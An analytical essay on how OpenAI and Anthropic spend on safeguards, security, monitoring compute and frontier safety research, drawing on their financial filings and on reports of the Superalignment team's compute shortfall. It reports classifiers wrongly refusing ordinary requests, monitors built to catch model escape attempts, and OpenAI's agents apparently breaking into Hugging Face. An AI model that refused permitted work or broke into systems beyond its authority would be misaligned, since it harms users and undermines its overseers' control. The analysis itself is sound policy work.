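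Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot project in which OpenAI had asked it to collect violent and sexual images. Some of them were illegal under American law. OpenAI said it had not asked for illegal images and blamed a miscommunication. It also said Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. That may be correct under the contract, but OpenAI chose the texts and agreed the price, so it could have made better pay and counselling a condition of the deal.

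## What the new functions cost

OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth $200,000, one of the few exact prices published for this kind of work. Neither lab has said what it spends in total on trust and safety, security, legal work and government affairs, and their financial statements don't show it. The statements do set limits on parts of the total, and a rough estimate of the payroll is small compared with the labs' research budgets. The computing power that safeguards use can cost much more than the people who run them.

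### Where each cost sits in the accounts

Most companies sort their costs by purpose. Cost of revenue covers delivering the product, which for an AI lab mainly means running models for customers. Research and development (R&D) covers building new models, sales and marketing covers finding customers, and general and administrative expense covers running the company itself. OpenAI's accounts follow this pattern. A security engineer's salary is harder to classify, because the engineer may protect research computers one day and customer data the next.

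Anthropic's S-1 groups costs largely by what the company paid for, such as computing power and staff. An abuse investigator's salary is therefore in the same total as the salary of someone who trains models.

The table below is an inference from common accounting practice, since neither company has published such a breakdown.

| Cost | Probable place at OpenAI | Probable place at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
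| Running classifiers on customers' messages | Cost of revenue | Compute and infrastructure |
| Monitoring models during training and tests | R&D | Compute and infrastructure |
| Engineers who build classifiers | R&D | Personnel |
| Reviewers and investigators | Cost of revenue or administrative | Personnel, or other costs if they are contractors |
| Security staff | R&D and administrative | Personnel |
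| In-house lawyers and lobbyists | Administrative | Personnel |
| Outside law firms and settlements | Administrative | Other costs |

The entries for lawyers and lobbyists are the most reliable, because companies nearly always count their cost as administrative. Reviewers are the hardest to classify. Some of the growth in OpenAI's R&D spending may be security spending, so a larger R&D total doesn't prove that the company did more research, let alone more safety research.

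### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's financial figures for 2024 and 2025 became public in June 2026, after the independent journalist Ed Zitron obtained them. TechSpot summarizes them. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified*, the Financial Times confirmed with people familiar with the matter that the figures were audited.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
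|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 times |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | 2.8 times |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 times |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | about $0.9 billion | about $1.6 billion | 1.7 times |
| Total costs | about $12.5 billion | about $34 billion | 2.7 times |

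Neither report gives the administrative line, but it can be estimated. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion. Adding that to revenue gives total costs of about $34 billion, as the Financial Times reported. Subtracting the three known lines leaves about $1.6 billion, most of which is probably administrative expense.

This remainder grew more slowly than any other cost. Its share of total costs fell from about 7% to less than 5% in a year when OpenAI was hiring lawyers quickly and defending itself against lawsuits from authors, newspapers and bereaved families. At $500,000 each, OpenAI's 90 or so lawyers would have cost $45 million, or about 3% of the remainder. The rest presumably went on finance, human resources, offices, outside law firms and other expenses.

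Even if legal work and government affairs had accounted for the entire $1.6 billion, they would have cost about 8% as much as R&D, and the real figure must be far lower. So they can't have taken much money from research at OpenAI in 2025. Security and safeguards staff might have, because their pay may already be included in R&D spending.

Of the $19.18 billion that OpenAI classified as R&D, more than half ($10.59 billion) went to Microsoft, presumably for computing power. This affects any comparison of R&D spending with payroll.

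### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's figures come from its draft and public share filings. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the 2025 results, and *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) covers the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, summarise the third-quarter results, which were added in the amended filing of November 2.

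| Anthropic | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All other operating costs | $5.3 billion | $8.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |

In the first half of 2026, the $8.0 billion of other costs included $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. That leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else, probably including outside law firms, contractors, insurance and office rent. This remainder is not comparable to OpenAI's for the whole of 2025, which is close in size but includes administrative staff salaries.

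One-off items can easily hide the cost of the new departments. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement presumably accounts for more than a quarter of Anthropic's other costs in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the company recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. An outsider who saw "other costs" rise by $2 billion might wrongly attribute the increase to spending on lawyers and security.

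Both companies have also reported net losses, about $39 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and $104 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. Most of these losses are accounting charges that arose because the companies became more valuable, so they are almost useless as a measure of what either company spent.

### An estimate of the payroll

If 500 people work in the new departments at one lab and each costs $500,000 a year, the total is $250 million a year, or 1.3% of OpenAI's R&D expense in 2025. Both the headcount and the cost per person are guesses.

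| Staff | At $350,000 each | At $500,000 each | At $1.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $70 million (0.4%) | $100 million (0.5%) | $240 million (1.3%) |
| 500 | $175 million (0.9%) | $250 million (1.3%) | $600 million (3.1%) |
| 1,000 | $350 million (1.8%) | $500 million (2.6%) | $1.2 billion (6.3%) |

The percentages are shares of OpenAI's 2025 R&D. The bottom row is hard to believe for that year, because 1,000 people would have been a third of the company in October 2025. Five hundred would have been a sixth, which is already a high estimate for departments that included about 90 lawyers and a "small team" reading the most worrying conversations.

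The best evidence on headcount is Anthropic's figure of 5.2% of staff in security and related roles. That share implies about 275 people in September 2026, who would cost nearly $140 million a year at $500,000 each. There is no such figure for trust and safety or threat intelligence.

Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost of an Anthropic employee at more than $100,000 a month, or about $1.2 million a year. The filing supports this. Personnel costs were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, which comes to about $99,000 a month for each of 5,300 people. The true average was somewhat higher because Anthropic had fewer staff earlier in the year.

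Much of this pay is in shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts stock-based pay at $2.2 billion for the same six months. If the personnel line includes all of it, as seems likely, Anthropic spent only about $950 million on salaries and benefits. That is about $360,000 a year per person, close to the lowest figure in the table.

The lower figure is better for judging crowding out. When Anthropic pays an employee in new shares, its existing shareholders own slightly less of the company, but there is no less cash for research. The $1.2 million average is also probably too high for these departments, because it includes researchers whom rival labs are trying to hire. Anthropic advertised an intelligence specialist's job at no more than $230,000, and OpenAI advertised even its head of preparedness job at $555,000 before shares.

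A count of the staff and contractors in each department, along with their pay split into cash and shares, would settle the estimate. OpenAI may supply some of the pay data if it publishes its own S-1, since companies that sort their costs by purpose usually report the stock-based pay in each category. Those categories would still combine lawyers' pay with accountants' pay.

The choice of denominator also makes the payroll look small. Without the $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, $250 million is 2.9% of the remaining R&D spending, more than twice the original share. It would be a much larger share of spending on frontier safety research alone. So a small percentage of the whole budget could still be a large sum to the safety researchers who might have received it.

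The estimate is also based on salaries, as if a lab could always hire more people. Hiring another lawyer takes only money away from an alignment team, but an engineer who can train a classifier is harder to replace. If one moves over from research, the loss is greater than their salary.

### Computing power

Payroll doesn't include the computing power that safeguards use. Each time a classifier checks a message or a monitor checks a model's reasoning, it uses computing power that could have served a customer or run an experiment. The usual measure is compute overhead, which is the extra computing power as a percentage of what the work covered by the safeguard already uses. A high percentage may still add little computing if the safeguard covers only a small amount of work.

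Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* described the classifiers that the company later used against weapons-related requests. Answering requests with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than answering the same requests without them. The classifiers added nothing to the cost of training Claude.

Its successor in January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut this to about 1%. A check that uses very little compute now covers all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This reduces the larger classifier's workload, just as a second filter reduces the workload of human reviewers.

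OpenAI's figure is for a different kind of work. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company announced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the added cost.

| Safeguard | Overhead | Percentage of what |
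|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Computing power for answering the requests they screen |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | about 1% | Computing power for answering the requests they screen |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | about 20% | Compute cost of the riskiest work, which the system covers |

OpenAI runs its monitor on only part of its work, so these figures don't show that it spends a fifth of its computing power on safety. They also don't show that OpenAI is twenty times less efficient than Anthropic, because detecting signs of an escape attempt, as OpenAI's monitor does, is harder than detecting questions about pathogens, as Anthropic's classifier does.

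The dollar cost of monitoring depends on how much of the computing it covers. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025. If all of that went to computing, monitoring a tenth of it would have cost about $210 million, not far below the payroll estimate of $250 million. The cost would have passed that estimate at about 12% coverage and reached about $2.1 billion at full coverage.

By the same arithmetic, for every $1 billion of computing power that Anthropic uses to answer the requests it screens, the 2025 version of its classifiers would add $237 million and the 2026 version about $10 million. That saving would pay for a large security department. The 2026 version came out of safety research, so in this case research made a safeguard much cheaper to run.

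### How fast computing costs are growing

Dina reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. It spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of that year.

That quarter's bill averaged about $107 million a day. The illustrative annual payroll of $250 million would have covered a little over two days.

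OpenAI has not published a comparable total. R&D and cost of revenue, the two expense lines that probably contain nearly all its computing costs, together rose from about $10.5 billion in 2024 to $26.7 billion in 2025. Those lines also include many salaries, so computing costs alone could have grown faster or slower.

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Sacra. That is almost four times what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the preceding nine months.

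A company that doubles its computing power does not need twice as many lawyers, but a monitor with a 20% overhead will cost twice as much if it covers the same share of the work. The computing cost of safeguards will therefore tend to grow faster than the payroll unless researchers keep making monitors cheaper or the company monitors a smaller share of its work.

The main limit may be the supply of computing power rather than money. Franzen notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud companies would supply. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. A company in that position can't always buy more machines to run a classifier, so it may have to take capacity from customers, training runs or experiments, possibly including those of safety researchers.

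This is the most plausible way for safeguards to crowd out safety research. The accounts cannot show whether it happened, because a prospectus does not record managers' decisions about which job to run next.

### Paused training

In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and have people attack them to find weaknesses. Constantin reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold after the two weeks ended.

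One reason was the break-in at Hugging Face, and the other was strong results on August 7 from internal tests of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a level that requires safeguards even during development. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

Nobody has published what the pause cost. Two weeks of OpenAI's R&D payments to Microsoft came to about $410 million at the 2025 rate. At 2025 prices, the pause would have wasted less than that, because it covered only one kind of training on certain models, and OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and tests of its safeguards. But OpenAI was presumably paying more for computing by August 2026, so the true figure could be higher or lower than $410 million.

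Delay is probably the larger cost. A lab that releases a model several weeks late may lose customers to a rival, and this will appear in OpenAI's accounts only as lower revenue. But some of the computers were used during those weeks to test safeguards, which is closer to safety research than what they would otherwise have been used for.

### Delayed releases and wrong refusals

In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released it on August 5, less than a month later. The delay was sensible because a company can't recall a model once people have copied it, and it was short enough that it probably did OpenAI little harm.

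Companies delay releases for many reasons, and they have some incentive to cite safety when a model isn't ready. Sacra lists stronger safeguards among the things that could delay Anthropic's releases, but it is warning investors of a risk, not reporting an actual delay.

Wrongly refused requests are easier to measure. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers increased Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Most of these must have been mistakes, because very few customers ask for help with weapons. The 2026 version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 requests per million.

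Those figures are averages, and a student asking how a virus enters a cell is much more likely to be refused than someone asking for a recipe. The people most likely to use a model for valuable medical research are also biologists, so a low overall refusal rate may hide a fairly serious problem for them. Anthropic's special access for life-science professionals should reduce that problem, though applying takes time.

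### Lost customers

The Pentagon is the clearest case of a lost customer. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Anthropic gave that up to keep two rules in its usage policy. The full amount would have been less than 1% of the $33.2 billion the company earned in the first nine months of 2026, but the government's attempt to stop military contractors from doing business with Anthropic put much more revenue at risk.

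Enforcing the rules against everybody else could cost more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about customers it had found breaking its rules. Those customers supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is at least six times the illustrative payroll for a full year.

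But Anthropic's net loss would be smaller than the lost revenue. It would save the cost of running its models for those customers, and while computing power is scarce it could sell some of that capacity to others. If many of those customers are copying Claude to train competing models, keeping them would also cost Anthropic future sales. Stricter enforcement might therefore pay for itself, although the company has good reason to warn investors of the worse outcome.

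Monitoring can also put off honest customers. Abuse investigators need records of what customers did, while a bank or law firm may want its supplier to keep nothing. Mowshowitz gives several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, including "data retention issues" with its Fable model, unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, but he does not say how much each contributed. If Anthropic retained the data for safety monitoring, some of the lost growth was a cost of safeguards, but that connection is a guess.

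### Costs that have not arrived yet

Some safeguards expose a company to costs that may never arise. Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with the outside organisations that test its models make it liable without limit for specified claims by third parties. These evaluators have good reason to ask for this protection, since an accident during a test could harm people unconnected with either organisation. Such an agreement may cost Anthropic nothing for years and then cost billions, and Anthropic warns that a sufficiently severe AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover.

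Routine costs may rise sooner. In its amended filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo says this would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic would then need more staff or computing power for safeguards just when its researchers, working much faster with AI's help, had the most uses for both.

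## What happened to the budget for frontier safety research

Neither company publishes how much money it spends on frontier safety research. The only figures are shares of computing power: what OpenAI promised in 2023, what insiders say it delivered, and what Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable because each is a share of a different total.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

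In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company admitted that it did not know how to steer such a system or keep it from going rogue. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

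"Secured to date" ties the promise to the computing power OpenAI had lined up by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't explain how it would spread the compute over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported several possible readings of the promise from a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had ever told the team which was right.

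| Reading of the pledge | Years 1 to 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full share every year | 20% a year | 20% |
| Equal parts | 5% a year | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1% or 2% a year | 14% to 17% |

All of these are percentages of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the last entry is what would remain of the 20%.

About half a dozen people told Fortune that the Superalignment team never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute had blocked its more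 ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

In April 2026 The New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. On the last reading in the table, that share would have been on schedule, so OpenAI could have said it had not yet broken its promise. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before the fourth year. Two investigations two years apart, one of which named the executive who turned down the requests, make it very likely that the team got far less than readers of the announcement would have expected.

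### The teams OpenAI closed

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. At least six other safety researchers, from different teams, had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

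A team's work can continue after the team is closed. OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument for this seriously but agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A researcher who sits with the people training a model has a better chance of changing how they train it, but that researcher's access to chips then depends on a manager who is mainly trying to produce a better model.

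OpenAI later disbanded two more teams: AGI Readiness in October 2024, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and Mission Alignment in February 2026, a handful of people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Neither did much laboratory research, so these closures are better evidence of how much OpenAI wanted internal advice than of its research budget. Tech Brew, summarizing The New Yorker's findings, wrote that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams.

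OpenAI has given several answers. In May 2024 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured testing the models OpenAI was building over developing theories about much later ones. That strategy is defensible, but it isn't what the company had announced ten months earlier. In 2026 Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* took this as the reason so many safety researchers had left. Altman added that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have known the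 term.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a current figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives many figures about its research, but not the share that goes to safety. It reports, for example, that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' work a day at customer prices. The most recent figure for OpenAI therefore describes a team that it closed in 2024.

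### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It published the estimate on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic chose to publish compute figures partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, a passage quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

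The company counted narrowly, classing work with mixed purposes as capabilities research and leaving out the classifiers that screen customers' messages. For example, it would not count a project that trained a model to follow instructions more faithfully, because that would make the model both safer and more useful. The 6% is therefore a fairly good measure of frontier safety research, as distinct from policing customers, though it is probably an underestimate.

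*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that governments or companies could use to limit capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield would rather classify harmless work as capabilities than let a company relabel capabilities work as something else. That is the right error to make when trying to slow AI down, but it means the definition gives only a minimum estimate of how much safety research a lab does.

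Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12%, and reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes took it to be the share of all R&D compute that AI-led research used, in which case it does not measure safety work. The other reading is that safety work took 12% of the compute within AI-led research. That would be encouraging, because safety would have had about twice its usual share in the part of research that is likely to grow fastest.

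One week is a short sample, because a single large training run could shift the percentages. The week also ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it predates any changes Anthropic made in response. The estimate is also Anthropic's own. The company said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, but the public may not see what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

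Compute figures also understate research that needs people more than chips. A researcher can spend a month working out what a small part of a model does and use very little computing power. Even experiments run by AI can be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared results. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute over 800 hours, roughly what Anthropic was spending on compute every 15 seconds that summer.

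Chips still matter, since Superalignment had ideas it couldn't test without them. A lab also has reason to run a method many more times when each run takes little compute. As agents do more of the research, a team's share of the compute will become a better measure of how much research it can do.

### A smaller share of a larger budget

Spending on safety research can grow even as its share of a lab's budget falls. If a lab's total budget grows from $1 billion to $10 billion while the share spent on safety research falls from 10% to 5%, safety spending rises from $100 million to $500 million.

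This matters for Anthropic because its bill for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was more than four times the bill for the same months of 2025. If research accounted for the same part of the bill in both years, safety's share could have fallen from 25% to 6% without any cut in the amount. Anthropic has not published the earlier share, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that both companies have been expanding their computing power faster than the world as a whole, so at OpenAI too the amount may have risen while the share fell.

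A larger amount may still not be enough, though. Altman and Brockman's standard was that safety work should match the stakes of each new model. If models become much more dangerous while the safety budget only doubles, the company has fallen behind by that standard. Safety research's share is a rough check on this because it compares the effort to understand models with the effort to make them more capable.

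None of these figures shows whether the new departments were responsible. That depends on whether they competed with the safety researchers for money, chips, staff or executives' attention.

### What safeguards could have taken from research

The essay *Two Anthropics* argues that Anthropic used to be a research lab and is now a company with a research function, which has to work within the company's constraints. That description sounds right, but it doesn't identify anything researchers lost.

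They probably did not lose much cash, since the payroll of the new departments is small beside OpenAI's research spending.

The best evidence that safeguards compete for chips and specialised engineers is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI added monitoring, moved production engineers to security and said that tighter controls would slow research.

How much safety research loses depends on which projects lose chips. Suppose a lab takes 1,000 chips from research to run a new monitor and cuts every project in proportion. At Anthropic's July ratio, safety research would lose about 60 chips and other research about 940. But managers might not cut in proportion. Alignment experiments may be the easiest work to postpone, because customers don't notice when one starts a month late. OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment suggests this worry is realistic.

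But the Superalignment case is also the main problem for the crowding-out account. The team ran short of chips between July 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI had fewer than a thousand employees for most of that time, and its new departments were tiny. Lawyers and investigators use hardly any chips, and the text classifiers of that period were small models, so the new departments can't have used the missing compute, which was roughly 18% of OpenAI's total.

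The two activities did compete for executives' attention, which is harder to measure. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. He stopped working at OpenAI after voting to fire Altman in November 2023, and five sources said the team's shortage of compute then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start. Murati temporarily took over trust and safety in the same month that OpenAI announced Superalignment, and she was involved in refusing Superalignment's requests for chips. This is weak evidence that one job caused her to neglect the other, because turning down a request doesn't take long and a less busy executive might have done the same.

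### Research that safeguards paid for

Some safety research exists because a product needed it. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, for example, developed the Constitutional Classifiers behind the company's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could not comfortably sell its strongest models without such a defence, so it had a commercial reason to fund the work, and another to fund the much cheaper 2026 version.

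Some of this work is useful beyond today's customers. A classifier that checks conversations for signs of weapons development has much in common with a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of an escape attempt. Both have to catch something rare without raising too many false alarms, even when an opponent may be trying to evade them. Traffic from real users also gives researchers examples they could not invent. Anthropic's Societal Impacts researchers, who built the Clio system, work closely with its Policy and Safeguards teams.

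OpenAI's pause in August had a similar effect. After the company shut down and then restored its training systems on July 20, most of the experiments it ran on Astra until August 6 were meant to test safety and security improvements. Measured by chips, these experiments made up most of the reinforcement learning runs on its most capable model. OpenAI would probably not have given so large a share of that model's training to safety tests without the break-in.

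This kind of research competes with safeguards for researchers, but not for money or computing power, because the same need drives funding for both. Few people can design a classifier that withstands determined attackers, and those people could also study whether a model is hiding its goals. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team added to safety research if its members were hired from outside the field, but it crowded out alignment research if they would otherwise have worked on alignment at Anthropic. Anthropic has not published a list of where they came from.

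A company that sells a chatbot urgently needs to stop people from getting weapons recipes out of it. It has much less commercial reason to study how to supervise a system smarter than all humans combined, which was Superalignment's subject. Commercial need therefore explains why some safety research grew, but it gives no reason to expect growth in the kind that OpenAI cut back.

### What the companies call safety

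"Safety" now covers much more than frontier safety research. Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals lists four areas: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It therefore groups preventing model theft, blocking dangerous customers and lobbying for better laws with research on whether models themselves might cause harm. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* defines safety even more broadly, as enabling AI's positive effects by reducing the negative ones, which would include almost anything a responsible company does.

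A lab could use such a definition to report growth in safety spending while its spending on alignment research stayed flat. If a company kept alignment research at $100 million a year but raised spending on security and safeguards from $50 million to $400 million over two years, it could truthfully announce that its safety budget had more than tripled.

The two activities compete here mainly for credit, and for the attention from executives and the public that comes with it. If one large number satisfies the board, journalists and job applicants, nobody has much reason to ask what it includes.

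Anthropic's 6% is the best evidence against this account. The company could have included its classifiers and mixed-purpose work and announced a much higher percentage. Its choice of the stricter count suggests that at least some people there care about the difference. Neither company seems to have published a combined safety total in dollars, so a broad definition currently has little to inflate. That could change if lawmakers or investors start asking for one.

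The broad definition also makes sense because a model that thieves can copy is dangerous however well its makers understand it. But if the company adds all the spending together, a reader of the total can't see whether it cut the research.

### Model training and products

At Anthropic in July, about 94% of R&D compute went to work that the company did not count as safety. Even if some of that work had mixed purposes, research meant to improve models used far more compute than safety research, and serving customers took additional compute. Both compete with safety research for chips much more than the new departments do. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said compute was limited because "there's so much demand" for every model OpenAI makes.

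The shortage has affected other researchers too. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Superalignment's trouble therefore looks less exceptional. Under pressure from rivals, OpenAI seems to have favoured its main product over work whose benefits were distant.

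On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute would "naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise".

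This considerably weakens the claim that safeguards crowded out safety research. If OpenAI had never built its monitors, the chips they use would probably have gone to training another model rather than to safety researchers, whose requests OpenAI's leaders had been turning down since well before the monitors existed.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats the choice as an economic problem in which a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any advance can be delayed. The lab can take extra compute for safety from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it also makes everyone wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers does not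 change when new abilities arrive.

Gan finds that a lab should take compute for safety research from customers alone if they would gain more than a certain amount once the period of rapid progress is over. Otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well. In his baseline, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more hopeful starting assumption. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule he tested that also slows capability research.

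The starting probabilities and the rate at which compute turns into safety are both assumptions, so 51% is not a forecast. The structure of Gan's model is more useful. It has no separate category for safeguards, and it works without one because a lab that wants more safety research has two much larger categories it could draw from.

One objection to blaming products is that they are hard to separate from the departments. OpenAI needed trust and safety staff because it had ChatGPT, and selling ChatGPT brought in both the customers who use up the chips and the money that buys them. A lab that had stayed small would have had no moderators to pay, but it also could not have afforded a frontier model for its safety researchers to study. Still, this doesn't explain why OpenAI, with so many more chips, could not find 20% of its 2023 supply for a problem it had called an existential risk.

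### What departing staff could see

Several people at both OpenAI and Anthropic have issued public warnings when they left. Their jobs let them see very different things, though their warnings are sometimes treated as accounts of the same thing.

Leike is the best witness on compute because he ran the team that asked for it. He wrote that his researchers had been "sailing against the wind" and were sometimes "struggling for compute", and five of Kahn's sources supported him. He was less well placed to know where the chips went instead, although when he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", he was blaming ChatGPT and its successors, not the people enforcing rules for them. His testimony is strong evidence that OpenAI left frontier safety research short of compute, but it does little to show that the new departments were the cause.

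Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he resigned in February 2026. He knew how one team divided its time between research and building defences for a product, but his resignation letter was mostly about wider matters. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had seen how hard it was for people, at Anthropic as elsewhere, to act on their values. The letter does not establish that his team lacked chips.

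Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He was judging whether the companies should be building such systems at their present speed, and he might have reached the same view even if Anthropic had doubled its safety budget.

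David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. In that job, he would have seen how much testing teams finished before a release and whether managers waited for the results. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. That criticism is more about executives' attention than about money. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Its two-week pause in August supports that reply, though it came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

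Anthropic's broadest answer to its critics comes from Dario Amodei, though he was not replying to Sharma or Coxon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The Pentagon contract supports his claim about revenue, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety research, since a company can turn down a customer and still give its safety researchers few chips.

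People who resign in public are unrepresentative, since contented researchers don't usually write open letters. But until 2024 OpenAI also made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company, so a former employee's silence was poor evidence that they had no concerns. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing it.

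### Logging compute by purpose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November 2026, proposes that each company log every job that runs on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. This would replace much of this guesswork. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the proposal, work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and their main aim is to slow that development down.

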